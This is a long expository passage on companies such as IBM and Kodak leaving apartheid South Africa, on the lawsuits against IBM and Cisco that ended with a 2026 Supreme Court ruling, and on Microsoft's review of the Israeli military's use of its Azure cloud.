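Many companies also had less to lose by leaving than before. General Motors had been losing money in South Africa since the early 1980s, and its market share had fallen from 12 to 5 per cent. Analysts estimated that Kodak's sales there had dropped by 40 to 50 per cent in two years, according to The Press (1986). IBM still made a profit but was losing customers to Japanese computer makers.

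The 1986 sanctions Act then gave companies a reason to hurry. Few local buyers could pay for a subsidiary, so the departing company often lent them the money. Such loans might count as new investment, which the Act banned from 16 November 1986. General Motors planned to finance the sale to its local executives and lend them another $44 million to pay off the subsidiary's debts.

Companies rarely credited campaigners for their withdrawals. IBM cited business considerations, and a Kodak spokesman called the pressure on his company "still minimal". Sir Timothy Bevan, the chairman of the British bank Barclays, was more open when it announced its exit in November 1986. He called the decision commercial but admitted that protests had hurt the bank's business elsewhere, according to South African History Online. Students had campaigned every year since the 1960s to stop others opening accounts at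 Barclays. Companies had a motive to play down the pressure, since admitting that it worked could invite more, as Edwin Land had feared at Polaroid. Their denials are therefore weak evidence that the campaigns failed.

### IBM's sale to its staff

In June 1985 IBM was still defending its presence in South Africa. In a letter to the Los Angeles Times, published as *IBM's Policy*, the company wrote that it could leave "with very little financial sacrifice", since the country brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, but that it was right to stay and work for equality. It also described a "longstanding policy" of not bidding for business when it believed the customer would use its equipment for repression, and said it did not sell to the military, police, prisons, national security agencies or agencies that ran the passbook system.

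That policy was a smaller concession than it seemed, because US export rules already required most of these refusals. The list also left out the Interior Department, IBM's customer for the racial register.

On 21 October 1986, a day after General Motors announced its own exit, IBM said it would sell its South African subsidiary by the following March. The buyer was a new company under Jack Clarke, the subsidiary's manager. It would sell and service IBM machines without using the IBM name, and IBM would hold much of its debt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM to End Its Presence in S. Africa*.

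John Akers, IBM's chairman, attributed the company's withdrawal from South Africa to the "deteriorating political and economic situation" and did not mention apartheid. He said IBM wanted to act "before our freedom of action is further limited". Staff in South Africa apparently heard a different reason. An employee who later posted online as Wendy_40871 recalled managers saying at a meeting that IBM was leaving to speed up reform.

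Multinational Monitor listed the terms that IBM was negotiating with the buyer:

- a three-year renewable contract to import and sell IBM products and services
- a five-year renewable contract for spare parts and servicing
- possible access to future IBM technology
- loans from IBM, on which the buyer would pay interest

IBM completed the handover on 1 March 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Pullout From S. Africa Completed* (1987). The new owner was a trust called Information Services Management. IBM's roughly 1,500 employees, more than three-quarters of them white, became co-owners with a share of the profits.

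Very little changed for IBM's customers. The reported terms neither required state departments to give up their computers nor stopped the new company from selling to the state. If the Interior Department still had its IBM machines, it would have received parts under the five-year contract until 1992, a year after Parliament repealed the Population Registration Act.

US export rules still covered indirect sales of American-made computers that IBM knew about, so Multinational Monitor went too far in claiming that the sale freed IBM from the ban on selling to the police and other agencies that enforced apartheid. But the new company could also sell other makers' machines, and it had no reported duty to follow IBM's policy on repressive customers or tell IBM who its customers were.

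Church groups and other shareholders proposed a resolution asking IBM to stop selling to the new company. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that IBM opposed it. Dade County, Florida, may have had more success. It wanted to buy a large amount of computer equipment and kept a blacklist of companies that sold in South Africa. IBM had reportedly assured county officials that it would let the three-year contract lapse if they left IBM off the list. In 1989, as the contract neared its end, Tech Monitor reported that IBM had decided not to renew it.

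The 1987 sale seems to have done little to reduce IBM's trade with South Africa. Tech Monitor described the subsidiary as a $200-million-a-year business when IBM sold it, but expected IBM to ship $300 million of equipment to the country in 1989. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and customers may have been stocking up before the contract ended, but IBM remained a major supplier for at least two years after it had officially left.

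### Kodak's closure

Kodak announced on 19 November 1986 that it would sell its South African assets and dismiss all 466 employees. After 30 April 1987, no Kodak subsidiary or affiliate would be allowed to ship products to South Africa. A spokesman, Ian Guthrie, ruled out a management buy-out, licences, local agents and any "lingering or hidden presence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kodak to Pull Out of S. Africa, Cut Off Sales*. Most of the country's major newspapers used systems from Atex, Kodak's computer subsidiary, which would leave by the same date.

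Kodak's chairman, Colby Chandler, said the company could not foresee when apartheid would end and did not want to keep carrying the risk. He also blamed apartheid for much of the South African economy's weakness. Guthrie denied that campaigners had forced the decision. But Timothy Smith, who ran a coalition of churches that lobbied companies, pointed out that a growing number of state and local pension funds had put Kodak on their lists of shares to sell. New York State's retirement fund was also sponsoring a resolution for the next annual meeting calling on Kodak to leave the country.

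Kodak allowed five months before the cut-off so that customers, such as hospitals that needed X-ray film, could find other suppliers, a spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Kodak to Leave S. Africa, Stop Selling Products There*. Kodak evidently expected rivals to take over most of its trade. The ban could keep only Kodak's own film out of South Africa, and only if foreign wholesalers did not resell it there.

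Polaroid's withdrawal in 1977 had shown that such a cut-off could last, since its products were almost unknown in South Africa by 1986.

Kodak's staff suffered more from its complete withdrawal than IBM's did from the sale. The average worker received a year's pay and four months of insurance. Most were highly skilled, and Kodak expected them to find work quickly, but Black unemployment in some areas was about 60 per cent. Kodak also ended most of its multimillion-dollar spending on Black education and the townships.

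South Africa provided less than 1 per cent of sales at both companies, so the difference between their exits probably had more to do with their products and their position in the market. A hospital could switch to another brand of film within months, whereas a bank with an IBM mainframe needed IBM's parts and had years of records and programs stored on the machine. IBM also had a larger and still profitable business to protect.

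### How many companies kept a link

Kodak's complete exit was unusual. The Investor Responsibility Research Center studied the 114 American companies that left between January 1986 and April 1988. Debbie Budlender reported in *Assessing the effects of disinvestment by US companies* (1989) that at least half of them (57) kept a link with their former subsidiary. These links included licences, loans, management contracts, product sales and buy-back clauses, which let the seller buy the business back later.

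Only 13 of the 114 closed down completely. In an article published alongside Budlender's, Mike Sarakinsky noted that these 13 had employed just over 1,000 people, about 3 per cent of the workforce at the companies with known figures. The remaining 44 or so sold their subsidiaries and kept no known links, though the researchers may have missed some.

The best-known exits show how the links worked:

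| Company | New owner | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Its local executives | Car kits and components from abroad, licence fees, loans |
| IBM | A trust for its employees | Computers, parts, servicing, loans |
| Coca-Cola | Local bottlers, with former managers running the franchises | Syrup from a factory moved to Swaziland, licence fees |
| Exxon | A trust in Jersey, financed by an Exxon loan | Imported supplies, existing technology, fees |
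| Kodak | None | Nothing |

Under Exxon's arrangement, the trust would give its profits to South African charities once it had repaid the loan. But the companies it owned also paid Exxon fees, which could reduce those profits, and they kept supplying the South African government. Their managers would not tell Budlender how much they sold to the government.

Budlender interviewed more than 100 people, most of them from unions and anti-apartheid organisations. Many were angry about what they called sham withdrawals. They wanted departing companies to negotiate with their workers and give the public full information. If a company sold its business, they wanted the buyer to promise not to deal with the government or the homelands, which would have made the withdrawal a customer ban as well. Most interviewees were campaigners, so their views are weak evidence of what South Africans in general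 thought, but Coca-Cola, one of the companies they criticised, had endowed the foundation that commissioned the research.

### Would someone else supply?

Opponents of withdrawal argued that it achieved nothing because another company would sell the same goods. The man in Soweto who defended the pass camera to Polaroid's visitors in 1970 had already made this argument.

How much a country loses depends on the size of the departing firm and how much of the gap its rivals fill. As an illustration, suppose that a firm with half the market leaves and its rivals replace 80 per cent of what it sold. The rivals' extra sales equal 40 per cent of the original market, so the country loses 10 per cent of its supply:

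0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1

On the same assumption, a firm with 5 per cent of the market would reduce supply by only 1 per cent by withdrawing. Rivals therefore weaken a refusal when they fill part of the gap, but cancel it only if they fill all of it. A dominant supplier's refusal has much more effect than a small one's.

IBM's share of the South African computer market was close to that of the larger firm in the example. But IBM kept supplying its successor, so rivals had almost no gap to fill in 1987. About a year after the exit, the successor merged with one of the two local companies that sold mainframes made by the Japanese company Hitachi. These mainframes ran IBM's software, so many customers could have switched without rewriting their programs. When the 1989 reports suggested that IBM would stop supplying, Hitachi promised not to increase its exports to fill the gap. Tech Monitor reported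 that most observers doubted this promise.

Other American computer makers also sold to local buyers. NCR, whose customers included most of South Africa's banks and large retailers, sold 50.1 per cent of its subsidiary there to a local electronics group and the rest to unnamed European investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NCR Is 3rd Big Firm to Leave S. Africa in ’89* (1989).

The substitution argument fits what happened in this market, though largely because departing companies arranged their own replacements. It is a less convincing prediction of what would have happened if they had all stopped selling. By Conrad's count, American companies made three-quarters of computer sales in South Africa in 1980. If all of them had cut off supplies at once, the remaining foreign suppliers would have had to deliver four times as much to replace them. A single company that refuses can expect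 its rivals to fill most of the gap, but they may not be able to if many refuse together.

The argument also leaves out the objection that supplying a racial register is wrong even if another company will do so the next day. Richard Knight of the American Committee on Africa, a campaign group, by contrast cared about results and wanted to "end the sale of key technology, like computers". The prospect of another supplier stepping in is a much bigger problem for his position than for a company that simply refuses to take part.

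The Sullivan signatories made another version of the argument when they warned that new owners would do less for workers. *Blacks Are The Losers As US Companies Pull Out* (1988), an article in a South African magazine that opposed sanctions, quoted the Investor Responsibility Research Center's finding that the exits were "contributing to a consolidation of economic power" by whites. About three-fifths of the companies had sold to South African firms or local managers. Training and promotion for Black workers had largely stayed the same, but new owners with loans to repay often cut donations to community projects and anti-apartheid groups. These findings only partly support the companies' claim, since outside projects suffered more than conditions at work.

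Critics also blamed withdrawal for unemployment. The head of the American Chamber of Commerce in South Africa estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 people had lost their jobs between 1984 and 1988. Sarakinsky replied that most of these losses came from later reorganisations by the new owners. Even if the higher figure were right, it would be about 1 per cent of the rise in unemployment over those years.

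### What economists measured

If investors expected the campaign to hurt a company, its share price should have fallen relative to the market when news of new pressure came out. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, found that announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and companies' own withdrawals had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They attributed this to the companies' business there being too small to matter to investors, which fits the figures of less than 1 per cent at IBM and Kodak.

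By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had divested. But the three economists suggested, in a passage quoted in NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, that the campaign had mostly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent" owners. This is good evidence that divestment did not punish companies through their share prices, but the campaign may still have influenced managers, who also faced hostile annual meetings, lost city contracts and bad publicity. A consultant told Doerner that many chief executives were "tired of being hassled".

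Studies of South Africa's whole economy disagree more. Hefti and Staehelin-Witt, in *Economic Sanctions against South Africa and the Importance of Switzerland*, estimated that governments' financial sanctions cost less than 0.25 per cent of national output a year and trade sanctions about 1.3 per cent. The oil embargo hurt most because it raised fuel prices for everyone. The bans on new investment did little, partly because they exempted reinvested profits, which accounted for more than 80 per cent of foreign direct investment. Exporters found other customers for steel and coal, and President P. W. Botha's government set up an office for "unconventional trade" to help them get round the trade bans.

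Coulibaly found a much larger effect by treating 1985 to 1993 as a period when South Africa was cut off from foreign finance. Output per worker grew by 2.2 per cent a year from 1976 to 1984, but by only 0.8 per cent a year during the isolation. On average, output per worker was 9.5 per cent lower than if the earlier growth had continued, and investment was 25.6 per cent lower. Growth recovered after 1993.

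Judging by Coulibaly's own figures, isolation explains only part of that loss. Investment had peaked in 1981 and fallen in each of the next three years, before the banks left. Coulibaly also built a growth model of the South African economy that limited borrowing and added a tax on output to represent disinvestment. In its main version, isolation reduced output by about 3.5 per cent, roughly a third of the shortfall in the data. The result depends heavily on the share of national income the model assigns to capital. The loss is 1.2 per cent if that share is a third and 39 per cent if it is 70 per cent.

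Both studies put the capital outflow at about 2 per cent of national output a year. They differ mainly on the cause. Hefti and Staehelin-Witt counted only what official sanctions added, and noted that the largest outflow came in 1985, a year before the main sanctions. They blamed unrest, recession and the anti-apartheid movement for the rest, though they thought company withdrawals had a fairly small effect on capital flows. Coulibaly attributed the whole slowdown to the embargo, arguing that political risk was no worse than before 1985 and that the world economy was growing faster.

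Judging by the lending figures, bankers seem to have mattered more than departing manufacturers. The US General Accounting Office estimated that $10.8 billion left South Africa through debt repayments and capital flight between January 1985 and June 1989. Companies that sold a subsidiary on credit, as IBM did, took little money out of the country when they left.

The campaign may have done more by deterring new investment. According to Multinational Monitor (1985), John Chettle, who lobbied against divestment, conceded to the *Financial Mail* that the campaigners had "already won" in this respect because they had discouraged billions of dollars of new American investment. His admission is some evidence of the effect, since it went against his own side. But he had no way to measure investment that never happened, and the recession and the unrest would have kept some of those investors away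 anyway.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Apartheid's formal end came quickly. Botha fell ill in early 1989, F. W. de Klerk replaced him, and on 2 February 1990 de Klerk announced sweeping reforms. Philip Levy's *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999) stressed that these changes came several years after the sanctions, and that the sanctions did little economic damage. Levy gave more weight to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, which removed the government's fear that majority rule would bring a Soviet ally to power. Hefti and Staehelin-Witt pointed to a longer process in which industry's need for Black workers in the cities made the homelands policy unworkable.

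These causes also affected each other. Unrest in the townships frightened the banks, their withdrawal deepened the recession, and the recession made it easier for companies to leave. Campaigners abroad used news of the unrest to recruit supporters, and they also pressed the same banks. Nobody can compare South Africa with an identical country that had the uprising without the boycott. Timing doesn't show how much each cause mattered either, because a government may give way to pressure years after it begins, or because it fears more.

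Opinion surveys do not show that white voters gave in to sanctions. Hefti and Staehelin-Witt cite a 1989 survey in which most respondents still refused to give up apartheid, even if sanctions became tougher. De Klerk may still have been influenced by bankers and business leaders, whose views such a survey would hardly capture.

Parliament repealed the pass laws in mid-1986, before General Motors, IBM and Kodak announced that they were leaving and before Congress passed its sanctions Act. Those exits therefore cannot have caused the repeal, although the debt crisis and the threat of withdrawal may have contributed. The population register lasted another four years after IBM left.

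## Lawsuits against suppliers, from IBM to Cisco

IBM returned to South Africa in 1994, the year apartheid ended, by buying back a majority of the company it had sold to its staff in 1987. In 2002, Black South Africans sued IBM and other foreign companies in American courts over what they had supplied to the apartheid state. The litigation against IBM lasted fourteen years without a trial. In 2026, a similar suit against Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, ended in a Supreme Court ruling that stops almost all such cases.

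### A law made for ambassadors

Both suits relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear a foreigner's case over a tort that violated international law or a US treaty. A tort is a wrong for which a court can award damages.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) recounts the history of the Alien Tort Statute. In the 1780s, someone assaulted the secretary of the French legation in Philadelphia, and a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. Both governments were offended, but there was no federal court to hear their complaints. Congress passed the statute in 1789, but hardly anyone used it until 1980, when an appeals court let a foreign father sue the man he accused of torturing his son to death.

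The statute's weakness is that it gives courts jurisdiction over certain cases without specifying who has a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Supreme Court said judges could recognise such a right, but only cautiously. The wrong had to be as clearly defined and as widely condemned as the three offences Congress probably had in mind in 1789: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Judges also had to consider the effect on foreign policy.

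Torture met the standard for a clearly condemned wrong, but it was less clear whether victims could also sue a company that had sold the torturer something useful. The apartheid suits depended on this kind of claim, which lawyers call aiding-and-abetting liability.

### The Khulumani and Ntsebeza suits

More than a dozen lawsuits over apartheid reached American courts, and judges combined them in New York. Two, both filed in 2002, survived the early years. Khulumani, a South African organisation that supports victims of apartheid-era violence, brought one with individual victims. A group including Lungisile Ntsebeza brought the other. By 2008 the defendants included the carmakers Daimler, Ford and General Motors, the banks Barclays and UBS, the arms group Rheinmetall, IBM, and Fujitsu, the Japanese company that had taken over ICL.

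The Khulumani plaintiffs accused IBM and Fujitsu of supplying computers that the state used to restrict Black people's movements, track dissidents and pick out individuals for repression. This was close to the account campaigners gave in the 1980s, which historians later found exaggerated. The Ntsebeza plaintiffs accused IBM of supplying what the government needed to separate the races and strip Black people of their citizenship.

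The South African government opposed the suits at first. President Thabo Mbeki called them "judicial imperialism", according to the International Commission of Jurists. Desmond Tutu and other former members of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission filed a brief supporting the victims.

In 2004 Judge John Sprizzo dismissed all the claims, ruling that the statute did not allow suits for aiding and abetting. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2007. The companies turned to the Supreme Court, but four of the nine justices withdrew, leaving one too few to hear the case, so the appeals court's decision stood.

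Judge Shira Scheindlin of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York took over the suits and narrowed them in *In re South African Apartheid Litigation* (2009). She distinguished general business from supplying the means of a crime, reasoning that money and building materials can serve any purpose, whereas poison gas is itself the means of killing. She dismissed the claims against the banks and kept those against the carmakers over military vehicles. She also let the Ntsebeza plaintiffs continue suing IBM, but dismissed the Khulumani plaintiffs' claims against IBM and Fujitsu and allowed them to redraft those claims, according to the order on Justia, *Ntzebesa, et al v. Citigroup, Inc., et al* (2009). Fujitsu was no longer a defendant by 2015, so ICL's work for the pass authorities never reached a trial.

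JURIST's *Federal judge denies motion to dismiss apartheid lawsuits against US companies* (2009) reported that Scheindlin rejected arguments from the American and South African governments that the suits could harm relations between them. South Africa changed its position in September 2009, when its justice minister, Jeffrey Radebe, wrote to her that the court was now "an appropriate forum to hear the remaining claims". He noted that she had dismissed the claims against companies that had merely done business with the apartheid government, and offered to help the two sides settle.

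### An identity book for Bophuthatswana

In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled in *Kiobel*, a suit against the oil company Shell, that the statute is presumed not to cover conduct in other countries. Claims had to "touch and concern" the United States with enough force to overcome that presumption. The South African plaintiffs now had to show what IBM had done in the United States.

The plaintiffs' new complaint, from August 2014, was much more specific. Their lawyers, Hoffman, Chomsky, Giannini and colleagues (2016), later reprinted it with their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a request for the Supreme Court to take the case. The complaint centred on Bophuthatswana, the homeland for Tswana people that became nominally independent in 1977. The plaintiffs alleged that around 1978 IBM developed a machine and a program in the United States to produce the territory's identity books, and that an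 IBM project leader installed the system and trained the clerks. They also alleged that IBM kept the source code, so officials usually had to call the company when something broke.

Each book recorded its holder's race and ethnic origin. One plaintiff, a chief named Shole, said the authorities had moved him and his villagers from fertile land to an arid area near Botswana and replaced his South African citizenship. He then needed the new book to get a pension, send children to school or use a clinic. Another plaintiff, Mogoshane, said he had kept working in the mines with his South African papers until officials declared them invalid.

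This claim was better than the one about tracking dissidents because it did not depend on what police computers could do. The identity book harmed people by working as the homeland government intended. The plaintiffs also quoted Gilbert Jones, IBM's vice-chairman, who told Congress in 1976 that a company could not stay in South Africa without selling to the government there.

### Purpose or knowledge

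In *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co* (2015), an appeals court rejected the new complaint on 27 July. Judge José Cabranes wrote that Ford's South African subsidiary, rather than Ford itself, had built the police vehicles in South Africa, and that IBM's local subsidiary had likewise trained the clerks. He also wrote that IBM's bid for the passbook contract did not count, because an unsuccessful bid does not break international law.

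The identity book was different because IBM had allegedly designed the system in the United States. Cabranes accepted that this met the territorial test and that such documents were essential to racial separation, but the claim failed on IBM's state of mind. Under the court's test, a company is liable only if it gives practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime and does so "with the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Knowing that the help will contribute to a crime is not enough.

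Suppose a company sells a card printer to a ministry that is about to strip a minority of its citizenship, and the sales manager has read the ministry's plan. Under a knowledge test, the victims could use this to show the necessary state of mind. Under the purpose test, they would also have to show that the company meant to help take away their citizenship, and evidence that it wanted the ministry's money would not be enough.

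Scheindlin had chosen the knowledge test in 2009, concluding that in this area of law "there is no difference between amorality and immorality". She relied on trials after the Second World War. A British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm sold the poison gas Zyklon B to the SS, because he knew that the SS was using it to kill people. An American tribunal acquitted managers of the chemical company I.G. Farben who believed that the SS wanted the gas for killing lice. Later international tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda also judged helpers by what they knew.

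The argument for the purpose test comes from the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Judge Robert Katzmann had reasoned in the 2007 appeal that American courts should impose liability only where all the main sources of international law allow it. On that reasoning, if one important treaty requires purpose, a court that accepts mere knowledge goes beyond what the world agrees on. Scheindlin replied that the same treaty treats people as intending a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

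More of the precedents supported Scheindlin, but Katzmann's caution fits better with the Supreme Court's instruction in *Sosa* to recognise only universal rules. The purpose test also appeals to sellers of dual-use products, which have both civilian and military or police uses, because these sellers often know that a customer could misuse their products. But the test makes it harder for victims to win, because a commercial supplier can nearly always say that it acted for profit.

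Cabranes's application of the test is harder to defend. He wrote that IBM had developed a system to collect "innocuous population data", but the plaintiffs had alleged that the system recorded race for a government whose existence depended on racial separation. Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief for the plaintiffs, wrote in *Unrealistic Pleading Standards* (2015) that the court had set the pleading standard unfairly high. Plaintiffs rarely have a company's internal records before a case begins, and they cannot demand them if a judge dismisses the case at the start.

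Other appeals courts disagreed about the test. One in California had allowed a suit over child slavery on cocoa farms to go forward, reasoning that companies seeking the cheapest cocoa could be acting with purpose. Hoffman and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to settle the question, but it declined to hear the case in June 2016.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

In 2011, members of Falun Gong and their relatives sued Cisco and two of its executives, saying the company had helped Chinese officials find, detain and torture them. Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that began in China in the 1990s, and the government banned its organisations in 1999.

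Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised the plaintiffs' allegations in her dissent. The Communist Party wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, that would gather Falun Gong members' addresses, internet histories, finances and family details. Chinese engineers could not yet build it, so the party asked American companies for proposals. Cisco's chief executive met China's president to support the project. In 2001 the party chose Cisco to submit designs, and later awarded it contracts. Cisco engineers working from the United States created a system that could recognise Falun Gong members by their patterns of internet use. Interrogators used information about members' families to threaten the members into giving up their beliefs.

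The plaintiffs also claimed to have direct evidence of purpose. They said Cisco's brochures at Chinese trade shows had advertised its products as useful for the *douzheng* against Falun Gong, using the party's word for a violent political campaign. They also said internal files had called members "viruses". The South Africans had nothing comparable against IBM, whose chairman had told shareholders in 1977 that the company had found no repressive use of its computers.

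Cisco denied the allegations when the suit began and said that it did not customise its products to help censorship or repression. No court has tested either account at trial. A district judge dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023. Cisco then asked the Supreme Court to rule out aiding-and-abetting suits altogether.

### The ruling of 23 June 2026

The Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett for six of the nine justices, that courts may not create any new right to sue over violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute. Because this prevents victims from suing a torturer under the statute, it also prevents them from suing the torturer's supplier. The Court therefore did not settle the dispute over purpose and knowledge or decide whether Cisco had done anything wrong.

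Barrett gave two main reasons. The first was that creating rights to sue is Congress's job, and the Court had almost entirely stopped doing it in other areas of law. The second was that these cases inherently affect foreign policy, because even a suit against an American company requires a judge to examine what a foreign government did. She added that the Supreme Court had never used the power it described in *Sosa*. The ruling did not affect the three offences from 1789.

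One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that the Act does not cover people who only help others commit torture. The vote on that point was 8–1, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026).

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson on the Alien Tort Statute, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids both torture and helping torturers. She also thought the foreign-policy risk was small. The United States had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years and had sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses. China had objected to an earlier suit against its local officials but had filed nothing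 in this one. She wanted judges to weigh such risks case by case.

South Africa's experience supports both sides. Its government opposed the apartheid suits when they covered dozens of companies but accepted them once Scheindlin had narrowed them. A blanket ban would rule out that kind of change. But the courts took seven years to narrow the suits, and two governments objected during that time.

Sotomayor has the better evidence on the meaning of the 1789 law. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that foreigners could use it to sue Americans who had abducted enslaved people from Spanish Florida, even though such abduction was not one of the three offences. Barrett's argument depends more on how the modern Court divides power between judges and Congress.

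### What victims can still try

Barrett wrote that "the political branches or other international actors may well provide redress". Each of the remaining routes has limits:

- Congress could pass a law that lets victims sue suppliers and says whether they must prove purpose or only knowledge. It has had the power to do so all along.
- American prosecutors can charge people who conspire in torture abroad, but victims cannot start such a case themselves. The International Criminal Court tries individuals and not companies, and neither China nor the United States has joined it.
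- Sanctions and export controls can punish a company for selling to a forbidden customer. They do not compensate the people whom the customer harmed, and they cover only the customers and goods that a government has chosen to restrict.
- Courts in other countries apply their own laws. In 2021 French investigating judges charged executives of Amesys, which had sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, with complicity in torture. Such a case needs a link to the country where the court sits, and IBM and Cisco are both American.

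### What the ruling changes for suppliers

Supporters of the ruling see it as protection for companies that followed the rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group that filed a brief supporting Cisco, stressed that Commerce Department regulations had permitted the company's sales to the Chinese police. It said activists had been trying to impose "massive liability" on American companies for other people's abuses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* page lists two briefs on the same side. On this view, officials should decide which foreign customers are acceptable, and a company that obeys them should not have to defend the sale in court years later.

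Critics say the ruling removes victims' main route to compensation. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review article *Cisco Systems v. Doe* (2026) described it as severely limiting, and perhaps ending, meaningful lawsuits over American complicity in torture, forced labour and genocide. Under United Nations guidelines, companies should still respect human rights, but no court enforces the guidelines.

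The threat was never large. Sotomayor cited a study that found only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 had succeeded. But some defendants had paid millions of dollars to settle, and even a weak case could bring years of legal fees and bad publicity. Companies that supply foreign governments are now mostly free of that pressure.

The Cisco ruling may affect more than sellers of equipment. In July 2026 CACI (2026), a military contractor, asked an appeals court to throw out a judgment against it over the torture of detainees in Iraq, arguing that the ruling meant the trial court had never had jurisdiction. The detainees alleged that CACI's own employees had conspired with the soldiers responsible.

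The ruling's effect on what companies choose to find out is harder to predict. Where knowledge was enough for liability, suppliers had a reason not to audit police customers, because an audit might produce evidence against them. The ruling removes that reason, but it also lets a supplier that finds abuse keep selling without fear of a suit under the statute. Export law can treat ignorance more strictly, as the 1978 American rule on South Africa did with its "reason to know" test.

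## Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the Israeli military

After the Cisco ruling, American companies mostly decide for themselves which foreign security agencies to supply, within the limits of export law. In September 2025, nine months before the ruling, Microsoft chose to cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to Israel's Ministry of Defense, after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. A cloud provider rents out storage and computing power in its own data centres, so it can stop a service remotely. Polaroid and ICL could not do this with cameras and computers already in South Africa. Google and Amazon could also cut off the Israeli military, but in 2021 they reportedly signed a contract that forbids it.

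### The phone calls on Azure

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a joint investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It drew on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian had obtained. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's counterpart to the American National Security Agency, had moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

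The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had wanted wider surveillance since 2015, when Palestinians, many of them teenagers unknown to the security services, carried out a wave of stabbings. An officer who served under him described his response as "tracking everyone, all the time". The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects. In November 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who, according to the investigation, supported giving the unit a separate, customised area of Azure. The unit could then keep the calls of millions of people, and sources described its goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

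The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units had bought Azure services, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

Three intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza and make arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army lacked a good reason to arrest someone, it found an excuse in the archive. Other sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. The evidence about how the recordings were used is weaker than the evidence about their storage, because it comes from anonymous interviews rather than documents.

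Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The military said it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication, it also denied that Microsoft was helping or had helped it store or process data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry Azure cloud services.

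### Investigating without reading the files

The May statement came from an earlier review, which Microsoft opened because employees and the public had raised concerns. Microsoft (2025) said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also found no breach of its terms, which require human oversight of AI and forbid uses that harm people or affect them illegally. The company admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other providers' clouds.

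On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from a technical consultancy. The company said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

The reviewers read Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files. Microsoft's president explained to staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had promised its customers privacy and would not read their content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

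A cloud provider charges by usage, so it knows which services each customer uses, in what quantity and at which data centre. A bill for storing thousands of terabytes of audio and transcribing it every day could come from a company that records its customer service calls. If the customer is an intelligence unit, there are fewer innocent explanations, and its emails with the provider's engineers may mention where the audio comes from. One intelligence source said Microsoft's managers in Israel were not supposed to know what the files were, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

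Microsoft found nothing in May, although it had the same kinds of records then. The most likely reason for the different result is that the journalists had named a unit, a country and a type of data, so the second team knew what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian and said some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

It is also possible that employees who knew more had kept quiet. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reported in June 2026 that an internal investigation had examined "conflicting loyalties" among staff in Tel Aviv, some of whom had served in Unit 8200 or were still reservists there. The month before, Microsoft had announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, was leaving amid breaches of its ethics code in dealings with Israeli security bodies. Several other managers also left. EFF, the digital rights group that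 had backed the plaintiffs against IBM, complained that the public had to infer the connection between the departures and the investigation.

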